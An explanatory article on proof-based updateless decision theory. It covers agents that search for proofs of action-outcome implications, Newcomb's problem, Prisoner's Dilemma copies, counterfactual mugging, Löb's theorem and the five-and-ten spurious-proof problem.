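# Proof-based updateless decision theory: how agents use proofs about their own actions to decide, cooperate and bargain

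## Programs, proofs and updateless choice: the background

Proof-based updateless decision theory is a mathematical account of how agents that are computer programs choose actions. The agent runs inside a larger program that represents the world, and it can read both its own code and the world's. It searches for formal proofs of statements such as "if I output action 1, the world returns 1,000,000" and takes the action with the best proved result. The theory developed from 2009 onwards on LessWrong, a discussion forum, and later at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research group in Berkeley. It draws on decision theory, the study of which option an agent should take given its beliefs and values, and on the part of mathematical logic that studies what formal systems can prove about themselves.

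In most theories of choice, an agent updates its beliefs on its observations and then picks the best action. An updateless agent instead follows the policy (a complete rule from observations to actions) that looked best before it observed anything.

### A program inside a program

The programmer Vladimir Slepnev described the setting in its simplest form in *What a reduction of “could” could look like* (2010). A world program, U(), returns a utility, which is a number that measures how good the outcome is. While running, U() calls an agent program, A(), which returns an integer that encodes an action. Both programs are deterministic and take no input, and A() has the full source code of both. The task is to write a single A() that makes U() return as high a value as possible across many different worlds that A()'s programmer has not seen in advance.

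An agent that is a deterministic program A() with no input has exactly one output. If A() returns 1, then "A() returns 2" is false in the way that "7 is even" is false, and it is hard to see what the agent compares when it weighs action 1 against action 2. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014) treats this as the central gap in the theory of choice, because a procedure that ranks actions has to evaluate worlds in which a deterministic component does something that it does not do. Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Possibility and Could-ness* (2008) addresses an older form of the same worry, the complaint that a machine makes no choices because it could never have done anything else.

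Slepnev explains "could" in terms of the agent's reasoning. The agent assumes "A() returns 1" and derives what U() would return, then does the same for "A() returns 2". All but one of these assumptions are false, but as long as the agent cannot show which ones, each leads to a seemingly coherent description of a world. The agent then returns the action for which it derived the best outcome, which makes that assumption true.

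Vladimir Nesov, who worked on the idea with Slepnev, explained in *Controlling Constant Programs* (2010) how anything can "control" a program whose code already fixes its output. The agent usually cannot work out the output of U() directly, but by acting it settles which statements about its own action are true, and facts about U() may follow from those statements. Nesov also warned that the agent has to work out how the world depends on it, rather than look only for the places where U() visibly calls A(). The world might contain a second program, written quite differently, that always returns the same value as A(). The agent's choice fixes that program's output too, but an agent that looks only for calls to A() will miss it.

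### Newcomb's problem and the Prisoner's Dilemma

Newcomb's problem turns on such a second program. A very accurate predictor sets out two boxes. One contains $1,000. The other contains $1,000,000 if the predictor expects the agent to take that box alone, and nothing if the predictor expects the agent to take both. The agent then takes either the second box or both. With action 1 for one box and action 2 for both, the world program is short:

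```
def U():
    hidden = 1_000_000 if A() == 1 else 0   # the prediction
    visible = 1_000
    if A() == 1:                            # the choice itself
        return hidden
    return hidden + visible
```

The program calls A() twice, once as the predictor's model of the agent and once as the agent. Both calls return the same action, so U() returns 1,000,000 for action 1 and 1,000 for action 2. The agent can't do better by tossing a coin. Aaronson's *Dude, it’s like you read my mind* considers someone who takes one box with probability p, facing a predictor who fills the box with the same probability. The expected payoff is 1,000,000p + 1,000(1 − p), which is highest when p is 1.

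In the Prisoner's Dilemma, two players each choose once, without communicating, whether to cooperate or defect. Each gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the cooperator gets 0. The most important case here is when both players are copies of the same deterministic program.

Under causal decision theory, the standard account among academic philosophers, an agent considers only what its action causes and holds everything else fixed. In Newcomb's problem the boxes are already full or empty, so taking both always yields $1,000 more, and the causal reasoner takes both and leaves with $1,000. Against a copy of itself in the Prisoner's Dilemma, the causal reasoner assigns some probability p to the other player's cooperation, computes 2p for cooperating and 2p + 1 for defecting, and defects whatever p is. Many decision theorists defend this choice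 because defection yields more against either move. Soares and Fallenstein reply that the calculation includes outcomes that cannot happen, since two copies of one program never act differently. On this view, cooperation is better because the copies can only both cooperate, for 2 each, or both defect, for 1 each.

Under evidential decision theory, an agent judges each action by how good an outcome it expects given that it takes that action, so it takes one box and cooperates with its copy. But an agent that knows its own code and environment well enough gives probability zero to every action it will not take, and probabilities conditional on an event of probability zero are undefined. Evidential reasoners also pay for good news. In an example from Soares and Fallenstein, a trading program faces a 0.4% chance of a scandal that would cost it $150 million. An honest researcher who can predict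 the program, and who knows whether there is a scandal, requests $100 million from it if and only if either there is no scandal and it will pay, or there is a scandal and it will refuse. Once the request has arrived, paying is evidence that there is no scandal, so an evidential reasoner pays, even though paying does nothing to prevent scandals. A program that pays such requests loses about $100.2 million on average, while one that refuses loses about $0.6 million.

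### Dai's updateless decision theory

Wei Dai's *Towards a New Decision Theory* (2009) changed the question to what follows if a decision algorithm returns one output and not another. Dai asked the reader to take the position of the algorithm, which receives an input X, containing all its memories and sense data, and has to return an output Y. If it returns Y, every program that calls it on X receives Y, and so does every program that calls logically equivalent code on X. The theory therefore treats a predictor's simulation the same way as the agent's own body, and it needs no special rule for the copy in the Prisoner's Dilemma.

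Dai represented the world as a list of programs P1, P2 and so on, one for each way that the world might be. A full record of one program's run is its execution history, and the agent's preferences are a utility function V over combinations of histories, one history per program. The missing piece is how the agent knows which histories would follow from which output. For this Dai assumed a "mathematical intuition", a subroutine that assigns probabilities to them. McAllister, in *Wei Dai’s Updateless Decision Theory*, wrote the scheme out exactly. The intuition is a function M(X, Y, E), the probability that the programs produce the combination of histories E if the algorithm returns Y on input X. For each X and Y these probabilities add up to 1. The algorithm computes

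EU(Y) = the sum, over all E, of M(X, Y, E) × V(E)

and returns the Y for which this is largest.

The formula does not use the observation X to remove world programs or change their weights. Dai illustrated the effect with counterfactual mugging. A predictor called Omega tosses a fair coin. On heads it asks the agent for $100. On tails it pays the agent $10,000 if it predicts that the agent would have paid on heads. An agent that updates on seeing heads has nothing to gain by paying. Dai's algorithm pays because it still counts the tails world. If the agent starts with $100 and Omega predicts perfectly, an agent that pays on heads ends with $0 on heads and $10,100 on tails, an average of $5,050, while one that refuses ends with $100 either way. Where ordinary learning is called for, the algorithm gives the same results as updating. For example, if its task is to forecast draws from an urn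 of five red and five white balls, the best outputs are the proportions of red among the balls that remain.

In February 2010 Dai found a fault in this version, later called UDT1. He had assumed that an algorithm that picked the best output for each input would produce the best overall plan. A coordination game shows why it need not. The world runs the algorithm twice, once with input 1 and once with input 2. Each run returns A or B, and each earns $10 if the answers differ and nothing if they match. On input 1, the value of returning A depends on what the other run returns, and the algorithm has no evident way to settle that. The two runs share all their code, so any reason for one to return A may also be a reason for the other to return A.

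The repaired version, UDT1.1, computes the expected utility of each possible mapping f from inputs to outputs, using an intuition of the form M(f, E), and chooses the best. It uses its own input only afterwards, to look up the output in that mapping. In the coordination game, two of the four mappings earn $20. Both runs choose the same one because they use the same tie-break, so their outputs differ as required. The LessWrong wiki's entry on *Updateless Decision Theory* gives an example without a tie. An agent sees a coin and chooses between $10 and $20, but receives nothing if it would have chosen differently on seeing the other face. UDT1 may take the $10 if its prior beliefs imply that it would probably have done so on seeing the other face, whereas UDT1.1 always takes the $20.

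Choosing among whole policies takes a lot of computation, because the number of policies grows doubly exponentially with the length of the problem, as the pseudonymous researcher Diffractor calculated in *UDT1.01* (2024). With two possible observations and two possible actions at each of ten steps, there are about 2 to the power 1,000 policies. This is tolerable for a theory that aims to define the best choice, and not yet to compute it.

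### Proof in place of intuition

Dai called the treatment of mathematical uncertainty an open problem and the intuition subroutine a placeholder for the solution. All of the theory's difficulty is in that subroutine. One way to specify it is to draw a diagram of the world in which a single node represents the agent's algorithm, then change the value of that node and trace the effects. Soares and Fallenstein doubt that anyone can draw such a diagram in general. It would have to mark every place where the algorithm occurs, including copies in another programming language or in deliberately scrambled code, and every program that partly resembles it.

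The proof-based version needs no diagram, because the world is itself a program and the agent can use a formal theory to prove what U() outputs if A() returns a given value. The agent tries to prove action-outcome implications, which are statements of the form "A()=a implies U()=u" and give this report's subject its name. If the world contains a scrambled copy of the agent, any proof of such an implication must also show that the copy behaves like the original, so a general proof search replaces a separate step for finding the agent in its world. To choose a policy, A() can return a mapping from situations to actions instead of a single action. In problems with only one situation, such as Newcomb's, choosing a policy is equivalent to choosing an action.

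The theory lacks degrees of belief. A proof either exists or does not, so when no proof connects an action to an outcome, the agent has no basis for evaluating that action.

### Formal proofs and what they guarantee

The formal theory is usually Peano arithmetic, or PA. Its axioms describe the numbers 0, 1, 2 and so on, using zero, the successor operation s ("the next number"), addition, multiplication and induction. Two of the axioms state that x + 0 = x and that x + s(y) = s(x + y). These can be used to prove that 1 + 1 = 2, where 1 is written as s(0). The second axiom gives s(0) + s(0) = s(s(0) + 0), and the first reduces the right-hand side to s(s(0)), which is 2.

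A formal proof is a finite list of lines like these, each of which is either an axiom or follows from earlier lines by a fixed rule. A simple program can check whether a list is a valid proof. Another program can therefore generate all strings of symbols in order of length, discard those that are not valid proofs, and eventually find a proof of every theorem of PA.

PA is formally about numbers, but numbers can encode text, including programs and proofs. So "program A() halts and returns 1" can be written as a statement of arithmetic. When an ordinary program halts and returns 1, PA can prove it, if necessary by writing out every step of the run.

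An open-ended search for a proof never ends if no proof exists. Some versions of the theory therefore give the agent a halting oracle, an imagined device that correctly answers whether any given program halts. To learn whether PA proves a statement, the agent describes a program that searches for a proof and halts when it finds one, then asks the oracle whether that program halts. Slepnev's *A model of UDT with a halting oracle* (2011) uses the oracle only for this purpose. No real computer can contain a halting oracle, but Soares and Fallenstein accept it because they want to define the best policy, not provide a practical method.

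How far an agent can rely on proofs depends on whether the theory is consistent and whether it is sound. A theory is consistent if it never proves both a statement and its negation, and sound if everything it proves is true. Every sound theory is consistent, because a statement and its negation are never both true, but a consistent theory can still prove falsehoods.

Even a sound theory can give an agent worthless implications, because in logic "P implies Q" is false only when P is true and Q is false. If P is false, the implication is true for every Q. Similarly, a theory that proves "not P" also proves "P implies Q" for every Q, by the principle of explosion. To derive Q, assume P. Then "P or Q" follows, and combining this with "not P" gives Q.

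In the discussion under Slepnev's 2010 post, one commenter showed that an agent can choose badly if it relies on implications merely because they are true. In the example, U() returns 1,000 if A() returns 1, and 5 otherwise. The agent is given the statements "A()=1 implies U()=1" and "A()=2 implies U()=5", so it compares 1 with 5 and returns 2. Both statements are then true, the first because its premise is false, and the agent gets 5 instead of 1,000. Requiring proof is stricter than requiring truth, and in this world there is an easy proof that A()=1 implies U()=1,000. But a theory that could show in advance that A() does not return 1 would also prove the bad implication, and such spurious proofs are the main technical threat to the approach.

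### Programs and sentences that refer to themselves

An agent that proves things about A() needs its own source code, the code of A(). A program cannot simply contain a complete quotation of itself, because that quotation would have to contain another, and so on forever. Quining, named after the philosopher W. V. Quine, avoids this problem. For example, anyone who follows this instruction writes out the instruction itself: *Write the following phrase twice, the second time in quotation marks: "Write the following phrase twice, the second time in quotation marks:"*. A program can use the same method to build its own source code and then use it in any way, including searching for proofs about it. *Identity and quining in UDT* points out that the usual definition of UDT uses quining to determine which parts of the universe count as the agent, and traces a class of failures to that choice.

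Sentences of arithmetic can do this too. For any property of sentences that PA can express, there is a sentence G such that PA proves "G holds if and only if G has the property". This is the diagonal lemma.

The property that matters most is provability. Write □S for "PA proves S". Thus □(1 + 1 = 2) is true, and □(0 = 1) is the claim that PA is inconsistent. The box obeys three rules:

1. If PA proves S, then PA proves □S. (PA can check a proof that it has.)
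2. PA proves that if □(S implies T) and □S, then □T. (Proofs can be chained.)
3. PA proves that □S implies □□S. (PA can itself carry out the reasoning behind the first rule.)

The rules do not include a natural fourth, that □S implies S, meaning that whatever PA proves is true. Anyone who believes PA is sound believes every instance of this rule, but PA itself cannot prove them all. When S is "0 = 1", the instance amounts to the claim that PA is consistent, and Kurt Gödel's second incompleteness theorem shows that PA cannot prove this if it is consistent. A stronger theory may be able to prove it. *Agents that can predict their Newcomb predictor* gives the example of ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory, which proves that PA is sound. Gödel's theorem also implies that, if PA is consistent, adding the false axiom "PA is inconsistent" to it produces a theory that is consistent but not sound.

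This limit helps a proof-searching agent. Commenters on Slepnev's post asked why the agent in Newcomb's problem, having proved that taking one box gives 1,000,000 and taking two gives 1,000, does not go on to conclude that it will take one box. It could then prove that it will not take two, and hence that taking two boxes leads to any utility whatsoever. They answered that the agent cannot draw the first conclusion without knowing that its search will find no further, conflicting implications. That holds only if PA is consistent, which an outside observer can assume but the agent, reasoning within PA, cannot prove.

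### Löb's theorem

Martin Löb's theorem states that if PA proves "□S implies S", then PA proves S. PA can therefore prove this implication, the missing fourth rule, only for sentences that it can prove anyway.

For the proof, suppose that PA proves "□S implies S". By the diagonal lemma, there is a sentence G such that PA proves "G if and only if (□G implies S)". Informally, G means "if this sentence is provable, then S". The following steps can be carried out within PA.

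1. G implies (□G implies S). This is half of what G was built to satisfy.
2. □G implies □(□G implies S). The first two rules for the box give this from line 1.
3. □G implies (□□G implies □S). This is line 2 with the second rule applied again.
4. □G implies □□G, by the third rule.
5. □G implies □S, from lines 3 and 4.
6. □G implies S, from line 5 and the supposition that □S implies S.
7. G, because line 6 is exactly the condition under which G holds.
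8. □G, from line 7 by the first rule.
9. S, from lines 6 and 8.

Gödel's second theorem is a special case of Löb's theorem. Let S be "0 = 1". Then "□S implies S" means that PA does not prove 0 = 1, or equivalently that PA is consistent. If PA proved this, then by Löb's theorem it would prove 0 = 1.

Löb's theorem can also be used constructively, to show that a sentence H asserting its own provability is true. By the definition of H, PA proves "H if and only if □H". In particular, PA proves that □H implies H, so by Löb's theorem PA proves H. H is therefore true, although its definition alone seems to leave this open. Two programs that each cooperate if they find a proof that the other cooperates are in much the same position as H.

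## How the agent searches for proofs and picks an action

The agent that Slepnev described in 2010 needs only a proof checker and a limit N on proof length. It goes through every string of symbols up to length N, discards those that are not valid proofs in PA, and reads the last line of each remaining proof. If that line is an action-outcome implication, the agent records the action and the utility. At the end, it returns the action with the highest proved utility.

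```
def A():
    best = {}                          # action -> highest proved utility
    for s in all_strings_up_to(N):
        if s is a valid proof of "A()=a implies U()=u":
            if a not in best or u > best[a]:
                best[a] = u
    if best is empty:
        return 1                       # arbitrary default
    return the a with the largest best[a]
```

Inside a proof, "A()=a" abbreviates a formula of arithmetic. PA proves this formula when a is the agent's actual output. It disproves the formula for every other number, as Nesov explained in the discussion of *Notion of Preference in Ambient Control* (2010).

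The agent's search always stops, because it only inspects the text of finitely many strings and doesn't run U() or A(). This addresses the worry of one reader of *What a reduction of “could” could look like*, who feared that the agent might never stop because U() calls A() and A() has to evaluate U(). But the algorithm is hopelessly slow. With an alphabet of ten symbols and N = 200, the agent would have to check more than 10^200 strings, and real proofs in PA are much longer than 200 symbols.

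In Newcomb's problem the useful proofs are easy to find. Both calls in U() return the same action, so A()=1 implies U()=1,000,000 and A()=2 implies U()=1,000. Neither derivation looks inside A(), so its length does not depend on how complicated the agent is. If the search finds no other implications, it ends like this:

```
best[1] = 1_000_000     # "A()=1 implies U()=1000000"
best[2] = 1_000         # "A()=2 implies U()=1000"
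return 1
```

### Why the agent takes one box

The "if" in that last sentence needs an argument because A() returns 1, so "A()=2" is false, and a false premise implies anything. If the search found a proof that A() does not return 2, it could also find a proof that taking both boxes yields a billion.

Suppose that A() returns 2. Then U() returns 1,000. Every implication that the agent proved about action 2 has a true premise, so if PA is sound, its conclusion is also true, and best[2] can only be 1,000. But the agent has also found the proof for action 1, so best[1] is at least 1,000,000 and the agent returns 1, which contradicts the supposition. Therefore A() returns 1 and U() returns 1,000,000. Most of the theorems that the agent collects may have false premises, but the one it acts on is not vacuously true, because acting on it makes its premise true.

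A commenter on Slepnev's post showed that the search finds exactly one utility for taking both boxes, although the agent never takes both. Suppose the agent had proved both that A()=2 implies U()=1,000 and that A()=2 implies U()=2,000. Since U() has only one output, PA could prove that A()=2 implies a contradiction, and therefore that A()=2 implies U()=2,000,000. The agent would have found this proof too and taken both boxes, which the previous argument rules out. Nesov used the same reasoning in *Controlling Constant Programs* to explain why the untaken option looks like a coherent possible world although it is logically impossible.

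The argument uses soundness only once, to get from a true premise to a true conclusion. Consistency would be enough for this step, because A() and U() both halt. PA can therefore prove their actual outputs by writing out their runs, so any false conclusion about U() would contradict PA's proof of its actual output.

The limit on proof length, N, must be large enough for the agent to find the proof about action 1, or it may settle for the visible $1,000. Deriving 2,000,000 from two conflicting utilities takes a few extra lines, so the argument excludes only conflicting proofs short enough to leave room for those lines. With no length limit, PA can prove that A() does not return 2 by writing out the agent's whole run. It can then prove any utility for taking both boxes. These proofs don't affect the choice, because a record of the run includes the agent's inspection of every string up to length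 N and is therefore far longer than N.

### Why the agent cannot use this argument itself

If PA is consistent, no proof that A() returns 1 can fit within the agent's limit with a few lines to spare, even though the argument is only a paragraph long. With such a proof, the agent could use the spare lines to prove that A() does not return 2, and hence that A()=2 implies U()=2,000,000. It would then return 2, contradicting the proof that it returns 1.

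The missing step is to show that the search will find no proof of a higher payoff for taking two boxes. This follows only if PA is consistent, and PA cannot prove its own consistency. For a particular N, PA could confirm that no such proof exists by checking every string of up to N symbols, but writing out the check would again take far more than N symbols.

One reader tried to supply the missing knowledge as an axiom. If A()=a implies U()=u, A()=b implies U()=v, and u is greater than v, the axiom states that A() does not return b. This looks like a harmless description of an agent that maximises utility. A reply in the same thread derived a contradiction from it:

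1. One box implies 1,000,000 and two boxes imply 1,000, so by the axiom A() does not return 2.
2. Since "A()=2" is now refuted, A()=2 implies U()=1,000,000,000.
3. Comparing this with 1,000,000 for one box, the axiom gives that A() does not return 1.
4. But A() returns either 1 or 2.

The axiom causes trouble because it compares true implications, and every implication about an untaken action is true. The agent compares only implications it has proved within the limit. Its rule for choosing is also not an axiom of the theory in which it searches for proofs. The agent proves that A()=1 implies U()=1,000,000 and then performs action 1 without deriving "A()=1".

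### Controlling a fixed program from inside

Nesov held that an agent controls a fixed program by deciding which statements about its own action are true, and that it has to discover for itself what follows from them. He thought it a mistake even to tell the agent where its action enters the world, and gave a version of Newcomb's problem to show why:

```
def U3(action):
    hidden = 0 if B() == 2 else 1_000_000    # B(): the predictor's program
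    return hidden + (1_000 if action == 2 else 0)
```

The agent's output goes in as "action", and B() is a differently written program that always returns the same value as A(). If the agent varies "action" while holding B() fixed, taking both boxes always looks $1,000 better. Nesov's remedy is to replace the parameter with A(), ignore where the substitution was made, and work out from scratch how the result depends on A(). He named this ambient control because the agent's influence reaches every part of the world whose behaviour follows from facts about the agent's decision, rather than starting from one location.

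On this view, a decision problem needs to define only the utility of the actual world. The proved implications supply the possible worlds and their values.

Several readers of Slepnev's post asked what all this adds to a much simpler agent, one that replaces each call to A() in the world program with 1, runs the result, does the same with 2, and picks the better number. Slepnev conceded that it adds little as long as every influence passes through a visible call. The two methods come apart when the world contains a disguised copy, as in this Prisoner's Dilemma:

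```
def U():
    mine   = A()
    theirs = B()         # A() rewritten: different code, same output
    return payoff[mine, theirs]
```

An agent that only substitutes actions replaces A() with C (cooperate) or D (defect) and leaves B() unchanged. If B() returns C, the agent gets 2 by cooperating and 3 by defecting. If B() returns D, it gets 0 by cooperating and 1 by defecting. Defecting looks better in both cases, so the agent and its copy both defect, and each gets 1.

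A proof-searching agent can instead look for a proof that A() and B() return the same value. It can't prove this by tracing both programs step by step, because each run is longer than the limit. It has to reason about their code, for instance by using induction to show that the two searches have recorded the same entries after every string. The agent can then give a short proof that A()=C implies B()=C and hence U()=2, while A()=D implies B()=D and hence U()=1. It cooperates because 2 is the higher utility. If the equivalence were true but had no proof within the limit, the agent could not use it.

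*Two Attempts to Formalize Counterpossible Reasoning in Deterministic Settings* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2015) applies a close relative of the algorithm to the Prisoner's Dilemma between two copies. This version uses a halting oracle instead of a length limit. It goes through the outcomes 3, 2, 1 and 0 from best to worst, checks for each whether PA proves that some action leads to it, and returns the first such action. It finds no proof for 3. If PA proved that cooperating leads to 3, the agent would cooperate, its copy would too, and the payoff would be 2, so PA would have proved a falsehood. The same reasoning rules out a proof that defecting leads to 3. The agent then finds a proof that cooperating leads to 2, so it cooperates.

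A program that always defects would earn 3 in A()'s place, because B() would still cooperate. But A() cannot get the 3, because any reason that led its code to return D would also lead B()'s code to return D.

### Choosing a policy

So far the agent has chosen a single action and observed nothing. Soares and Fallenstein gave the version for policies in their 2014 paper. The world program, now E(), computes expected utility, and A() returns a complete policy:

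```
def A():
    for o in outcomes, best first:
        for p in policies:
            if PA proves "A()=p implies E()=o":
                return p
    return the first policy in alphabetical order
```

As in UDT1.1, the agent uses its observation only after this search, and that order is what makes the method updateless.

Counterfactual mugging shows the difference. In the original version, which Nesov (2009) set out in *Counterfactual Mugging*, the coin's sides are the other way round from Dai's, so Omega asks for the $100 on tails and pays the $10,000 on heads. The only choice is whether to pay when asked:

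```
def E():
    pays  = (A()["tails"] == "pay")
    tails = -100   if pays else 0
    heads = 10_000 if pays else 0       # Omega predicts correctly
    return (tails + heads) / 2
```

Considering each branch separately gives four conceivable averages: $5,000 for collecting the prize without paying, $4,950 for paying and collecting, $0 for neither, and −$50 for paying and collecting nothing. The agent starts with $5,000 and finds no proof that either policy yields it, because the prize and the payment depend on the same fact about A(). At $4,950 it finds a proof for the policy of paying, since (−100 + 10,000)/2 = 4,950. It returns that policy, and if the coin then lands tails, it hands over the $100.

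An agent that first updated on seeing tails would use a world program that contains only the tails branch. It can easily prove that in this program paying yields −100 and refusing yields 0, so it refuses. Its proofs are as valid as the updateless agent's, and the two agents choose differently only because their proofs are about different programs.

Omega can make mistakes, as long as E() includes its error rate as a number. If Omega predicts correctly with probability q, paying earns 5,000q − 50 on average and refusing earns 5,000(1 − q), so paying is better when q exceeds 50.5%. In *Towards a New Decision Theory*, Dai left the predictor as a separate function, and the agent's mathematical intuition had to judge its accuracy. An agent that searches for proofs, given that program, has to prove how the predictor's output relates to its own.

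Nesov asked whether it is right to pay, since an agent that has seen tails gives up $100 and gets nothing for it. One reply was that anyone who wants to be the sort of agent that pays when asked has to pay when asked. A commenter objected by imagining a second being, "No-mega", which gives $10,000 to any agent that would have refused Omega. If the agent meets No-mega with probability p and Omega otherwise, paying earns $4,950(1 − p) on average and refusing earns $10,000p, so paying is better only when p is below about 0.33. The answer therefore depends heavily on which worlds E() contains and on their weights, which proofs cannot supply, though this does not show that the algorithm is wrong.

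Choosing among policies is not sufficient by itself either, as Soares and Fallenstein showed with a case called retro blackmail. A researcher has the original source code of a wealthy AI system and can release a virus that will cost each of them $150 million unless the system pays $100 million. The researcher releases it only if confident that the system will pay. The system adopts its policy after the researcher has obtained the code. An agent using causal decision theory pays even if it chooses among policies, because it treats the stolen copy's behaviour as independent of its present choice. The proof-based agent goes down the list of outcomes 0, −100, −150 (in millions of dollars). It finds no proof that paying leads to 0, since a system that pays gets blackmailed. It refuses because it finds a proof that refusing leads to 0: the copy that the researcher studies would also refuse, so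 the researcher would never release the virus.

### Fair problems

No agent does well in every world. A world program could read A()'s source code and give zero utility to any program that searches for proofs, or it could count the steps A() takes and subtract utility for each one. Slepnev therefore limited his claims to problems he called fair, where the payoff depends on the agent's output and not on how the agent computed it. *UDT with Known Search Order* (Benson-Tilsen, 2014) makes this definition precise by treating the world as a program that takes the agent as input. The problem is fair if any two agents that return the same action in that world also receive the same utility.

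Newcomb's problem is fair because the predictor responds only to which boxes the agent takes. A Prisoner's Dilemma in which each entrant faces a copy of itself is also fair, because any program that cooperates gets 2 and any that defects gets 1. Slepnev did not count the Prisoner's Dilemma between two independently written programs as fair. An opponent that reads the agent's code may respond to the reasoning in it, so two agents that both cooperate could receive different payoffs against it.

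Benson-Tilsen adds a second condition, transparency, which requires that for each action, PA proves the implication giving the utility that action actually yields. The argument for Newcomb's problem then extends to every fair and transparent problem. Let u be the utility of the best action. If the limit is large enough, the agent finds the proof for that action, so the highest utility in its table is at least u. By soundness, the agent receives the highest utility in its table. No action yields more than u, so the agent receives exactly u.

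This guarantee depends on a complete search that keeps the highest utility for each action. An agent that keeps the first utility it finds can act on a spurious proof, unless a safeguard such as the chicken rule prevents it. Benson-Tilsen notes that in a fair problem, one could avoid proofs about A() by working out what would happen to a simple program that always returns 1, then to one that always returns 2, and so on. He keeps the proofs about A() because he wants to model agents that recognise copies of themselves by deduction.

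### When no proof turns up

If the agent finds no implication for an action, that action has no entry in the table, and the agent can't choose it as long as some other action has one. Suppose the agent proves that action 1 yields a utility of 5. If action 2 yields 10, but the shortest proof of that is longer than N, the agent chooses action 1. If the whole table is empty, the agent falls back on a default that doesn't reflect anything about the world. Slepnev suggested a random action or zero, and Soares and Fallenstein's version returns the alphabetically first policy.

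A longer search does not always help. Slepnev, writing as cousin_it (2010), listed an example among the theory's open problems in the discussion of *Another attempt to explain UDT*. Action 1 pays $5 and action 2 pays $10, and in either case the agent gets $1 more if anyone ever proves that PA is inconsistent. Action 2 is better either way. But to prove that it pays exactly $10, PA would have to prove its own consistency, and if PA is sound, it can't prove that the action pays $11 either. The same holds for action 1 with $5 and $6. The agent therefore never finds a proof of either action's exact payoff, however long it searches, so neither action gets an entry.

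When Slepnev asked for a mechanical procedure that leads to the right answer, Nesov replied that the agent should accept weaker conclusions. PA can prove that action 1 leads to 5 or 6 and that action 2 leads to 10 or 11, and both payoffs from action 2 are higher than both from action 1. This handles the example, but another commenter changed the numbers so that the ranges overlap. Action 1 now pays $5, plus $6 if someone proves that P ≠ NP (that some problems whose solutions are quick to check are not quick to solve), for a total of $5 or $11. Action 2 pays $10, plus $5 if someone proves that P = NP, for a total of $10 or $15. The commenter thought action 1 was probably the better bet, but that judgement depends on how likely each proof is, which an agent that uses only proofs cannot express.

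## How a misleading proof can make itself true

The agent in the previous section reads every proof up to its length limit before it acts. An agent that acts sooner can fail to choose a ten-dollar bill over a five-dollar bill, which is known as the five-and-ten problem. It fails because of a spurious proof, which is a valid proof that an action implies an outcome, where the implication holds only because the agent does not take the action.

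### Taking the five

Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, set out the problem with two short programs, in which x and y can each be 0, 5 or 10:

```
def U():
    if A() == 10: return 10
    if A() == 5:  return 5

def A():
    search for a long time for proofs of
        "(A()=5 implies U()=x) and (A()=10 implies U()=y)"
    if some proof has x > y:
        return 5
    return 10
```

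The agent receives whatever amount it takes. If the proof search is long enough, the agent takes the 5, even though it seems that no proof with x greater than y should exist, which would leave the agent with its default of 10.

Let P be the statement "A()=5 implies U()=5, and A()=10 implies U()=0". Suppose P has a proof. The agent finds it, sees that 5 is more than 0, and returns 5. That makes P true, because the agent gets 5, and "A()=10" is false and so implies anything, including U()=0. PA can carry out this reasoning, so it proves that if P is provable, then P. By Löb's theorem, PA therefore proves P, and the agent finds that proof and takes the 5.

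Every step is valid, and everything PA has proved is true. The agent takes the 5 because it has proved that if it takes the 10, it gets 0, and this implication is true because the agent takes the 5 instead of the 10. Searching longer does not help, since no further search will refute a true statement.

People don't seem to get stuck like this. In the discussion of *Decision Theory* (abramdemski and Garrabrant, 2018), Demski considered someone who knows that they will take the $10 and tries to imagine taking the $5. They may predict something absurd, such as that they would have to be blind. This does no harm, because the $5 is the worse option and they still take the $10. The formal agent never takes the better option because its absurd prediction is about that option.

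Demski and Garrabrant admit that they cheat slightly by having their agent treat the two actions differently. A proof can make it take the 5 but not the 10, which is the default. Without that asymmetry, the outcome depends on the order in which the agent searches.

### The derivation line by line

Benson-Tilsen derives the bad choice for an agent that finds one implication for each action and takes the action whose implication gives the higher utility. Below, A=5 means the agent takes the 5, U=5 means the world returns 5, the arrow means "implies", and □S means PA proves S. PA proves every line of the derivation.

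1. A=5 → U=5. This follows from the world's code.
2. □(A=5 → U=5). PA can check its proof of line 1.
3. (∗) The agent finds the proof of A=5 → U=5.
4. □(A=5) → □(A=5). This is trivial, and it introduces the assumption that the agent provably takes the 5.
5. □(A=5) → □(A≠10). The agent returns only one action.
6. □(A=5) → □(A=10 → U=0). A refuted premise implies anything.
7. (∗) □(A=5) → the agent finds the proof of A=10 → U=0.
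8. □(A=5) → A=5. By lines 3 and 7, the agent compares 5 with 0.
9. A=5. This is Löb's theorem applied to line 8.

The starred lines go from "a proof exists" to "the agent finds that proof". This step needs justification, because PA may prove both A=10 → U=0 and A=10 → U=10, and the agent uses whichever it finds first. PA can justify the step only if it can prove that, in the agent's search order, any proof that the 10 yields 0 comes before every proof that the 10 yields something else.

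Suppose the agent has a halting oracle and a list of utilities for each action. It goes down each list, asks the oracle whether PA proves that the action yields each utility, and records the first one that gets a yes. The proof works if the list for the 5 starts with 5, and the list for the 10 starts with 0 and then has 10. Line 3 holds because the first question about the 5 gets a yes. Line 7 holds because, if PA proves that the agent takes the 5, the first question about the 10 also gets a yes.

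Exchanging the numbers in this derivation does not give a proof of A=10. PA would have to prove that if □(A=10), the agent records a utility of 10 for taking the 10. But the agent checks for a utility of 0 first, so it records 10 only if PA does not prove A=10 → U=0. If PA proved both A=10 → U=0 and A=10, it would be inconsistent, and PA cannot rule that out because it cannot prove its own consistency. Benson-Tilsen points out that the starred steps cannot always be available, since PA would then prove both A=5 and A=10.

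The derivation does lead to the 10 if the agent asks about the possible values in a different order, starting with 0 for the 5 and with 10 for the 10. PA then proves A=10, and the agent takes the 10 after recording that the 5 yields 0. That record is also spurious, but it happens to favour the better action.

### Why comparing actions creates the risk

In *The 5-and-10 problem and the tiling agents formalism*, Fallenstein traces the fault to maximisation. An agent that wants a utility of at least 7, and takes an action once it has proved that the action achieves this, relies only on an implication about the action it takes. Because the agent takes that action, the implication's premise is true, so in a sound theory its conclusion is true as well. A maximiser also relies on implications about the actions it rejects, and their premises are false.

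Agents that settle for less than the maximum have the same problem. Fallenstein describes an agent that abandons its fallback action only if it can prove that another action yields more than the fallback. Suppose the fallback is to take the 10. If the agent finds a spurious proof that taking the 10 yields 1, and the ordinary proof that taking the 5 yields 5, it switches to the 5. The implication "if the agent takes the 10, it gets 1" is then true because the agent doesn't take the 10.

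In the discussion of *A model of UDT without proof limits*, one reader argued that spurious proofs could never affect the choice, because the implication for the chosen action is always true. The reply was that the chosen action still might not be the best one. If the agent proves that action 1 yields 5 and, spuriously, that action 2 yields 0, it takes action 1 and receives 5, although action 2 would have yielded 10.

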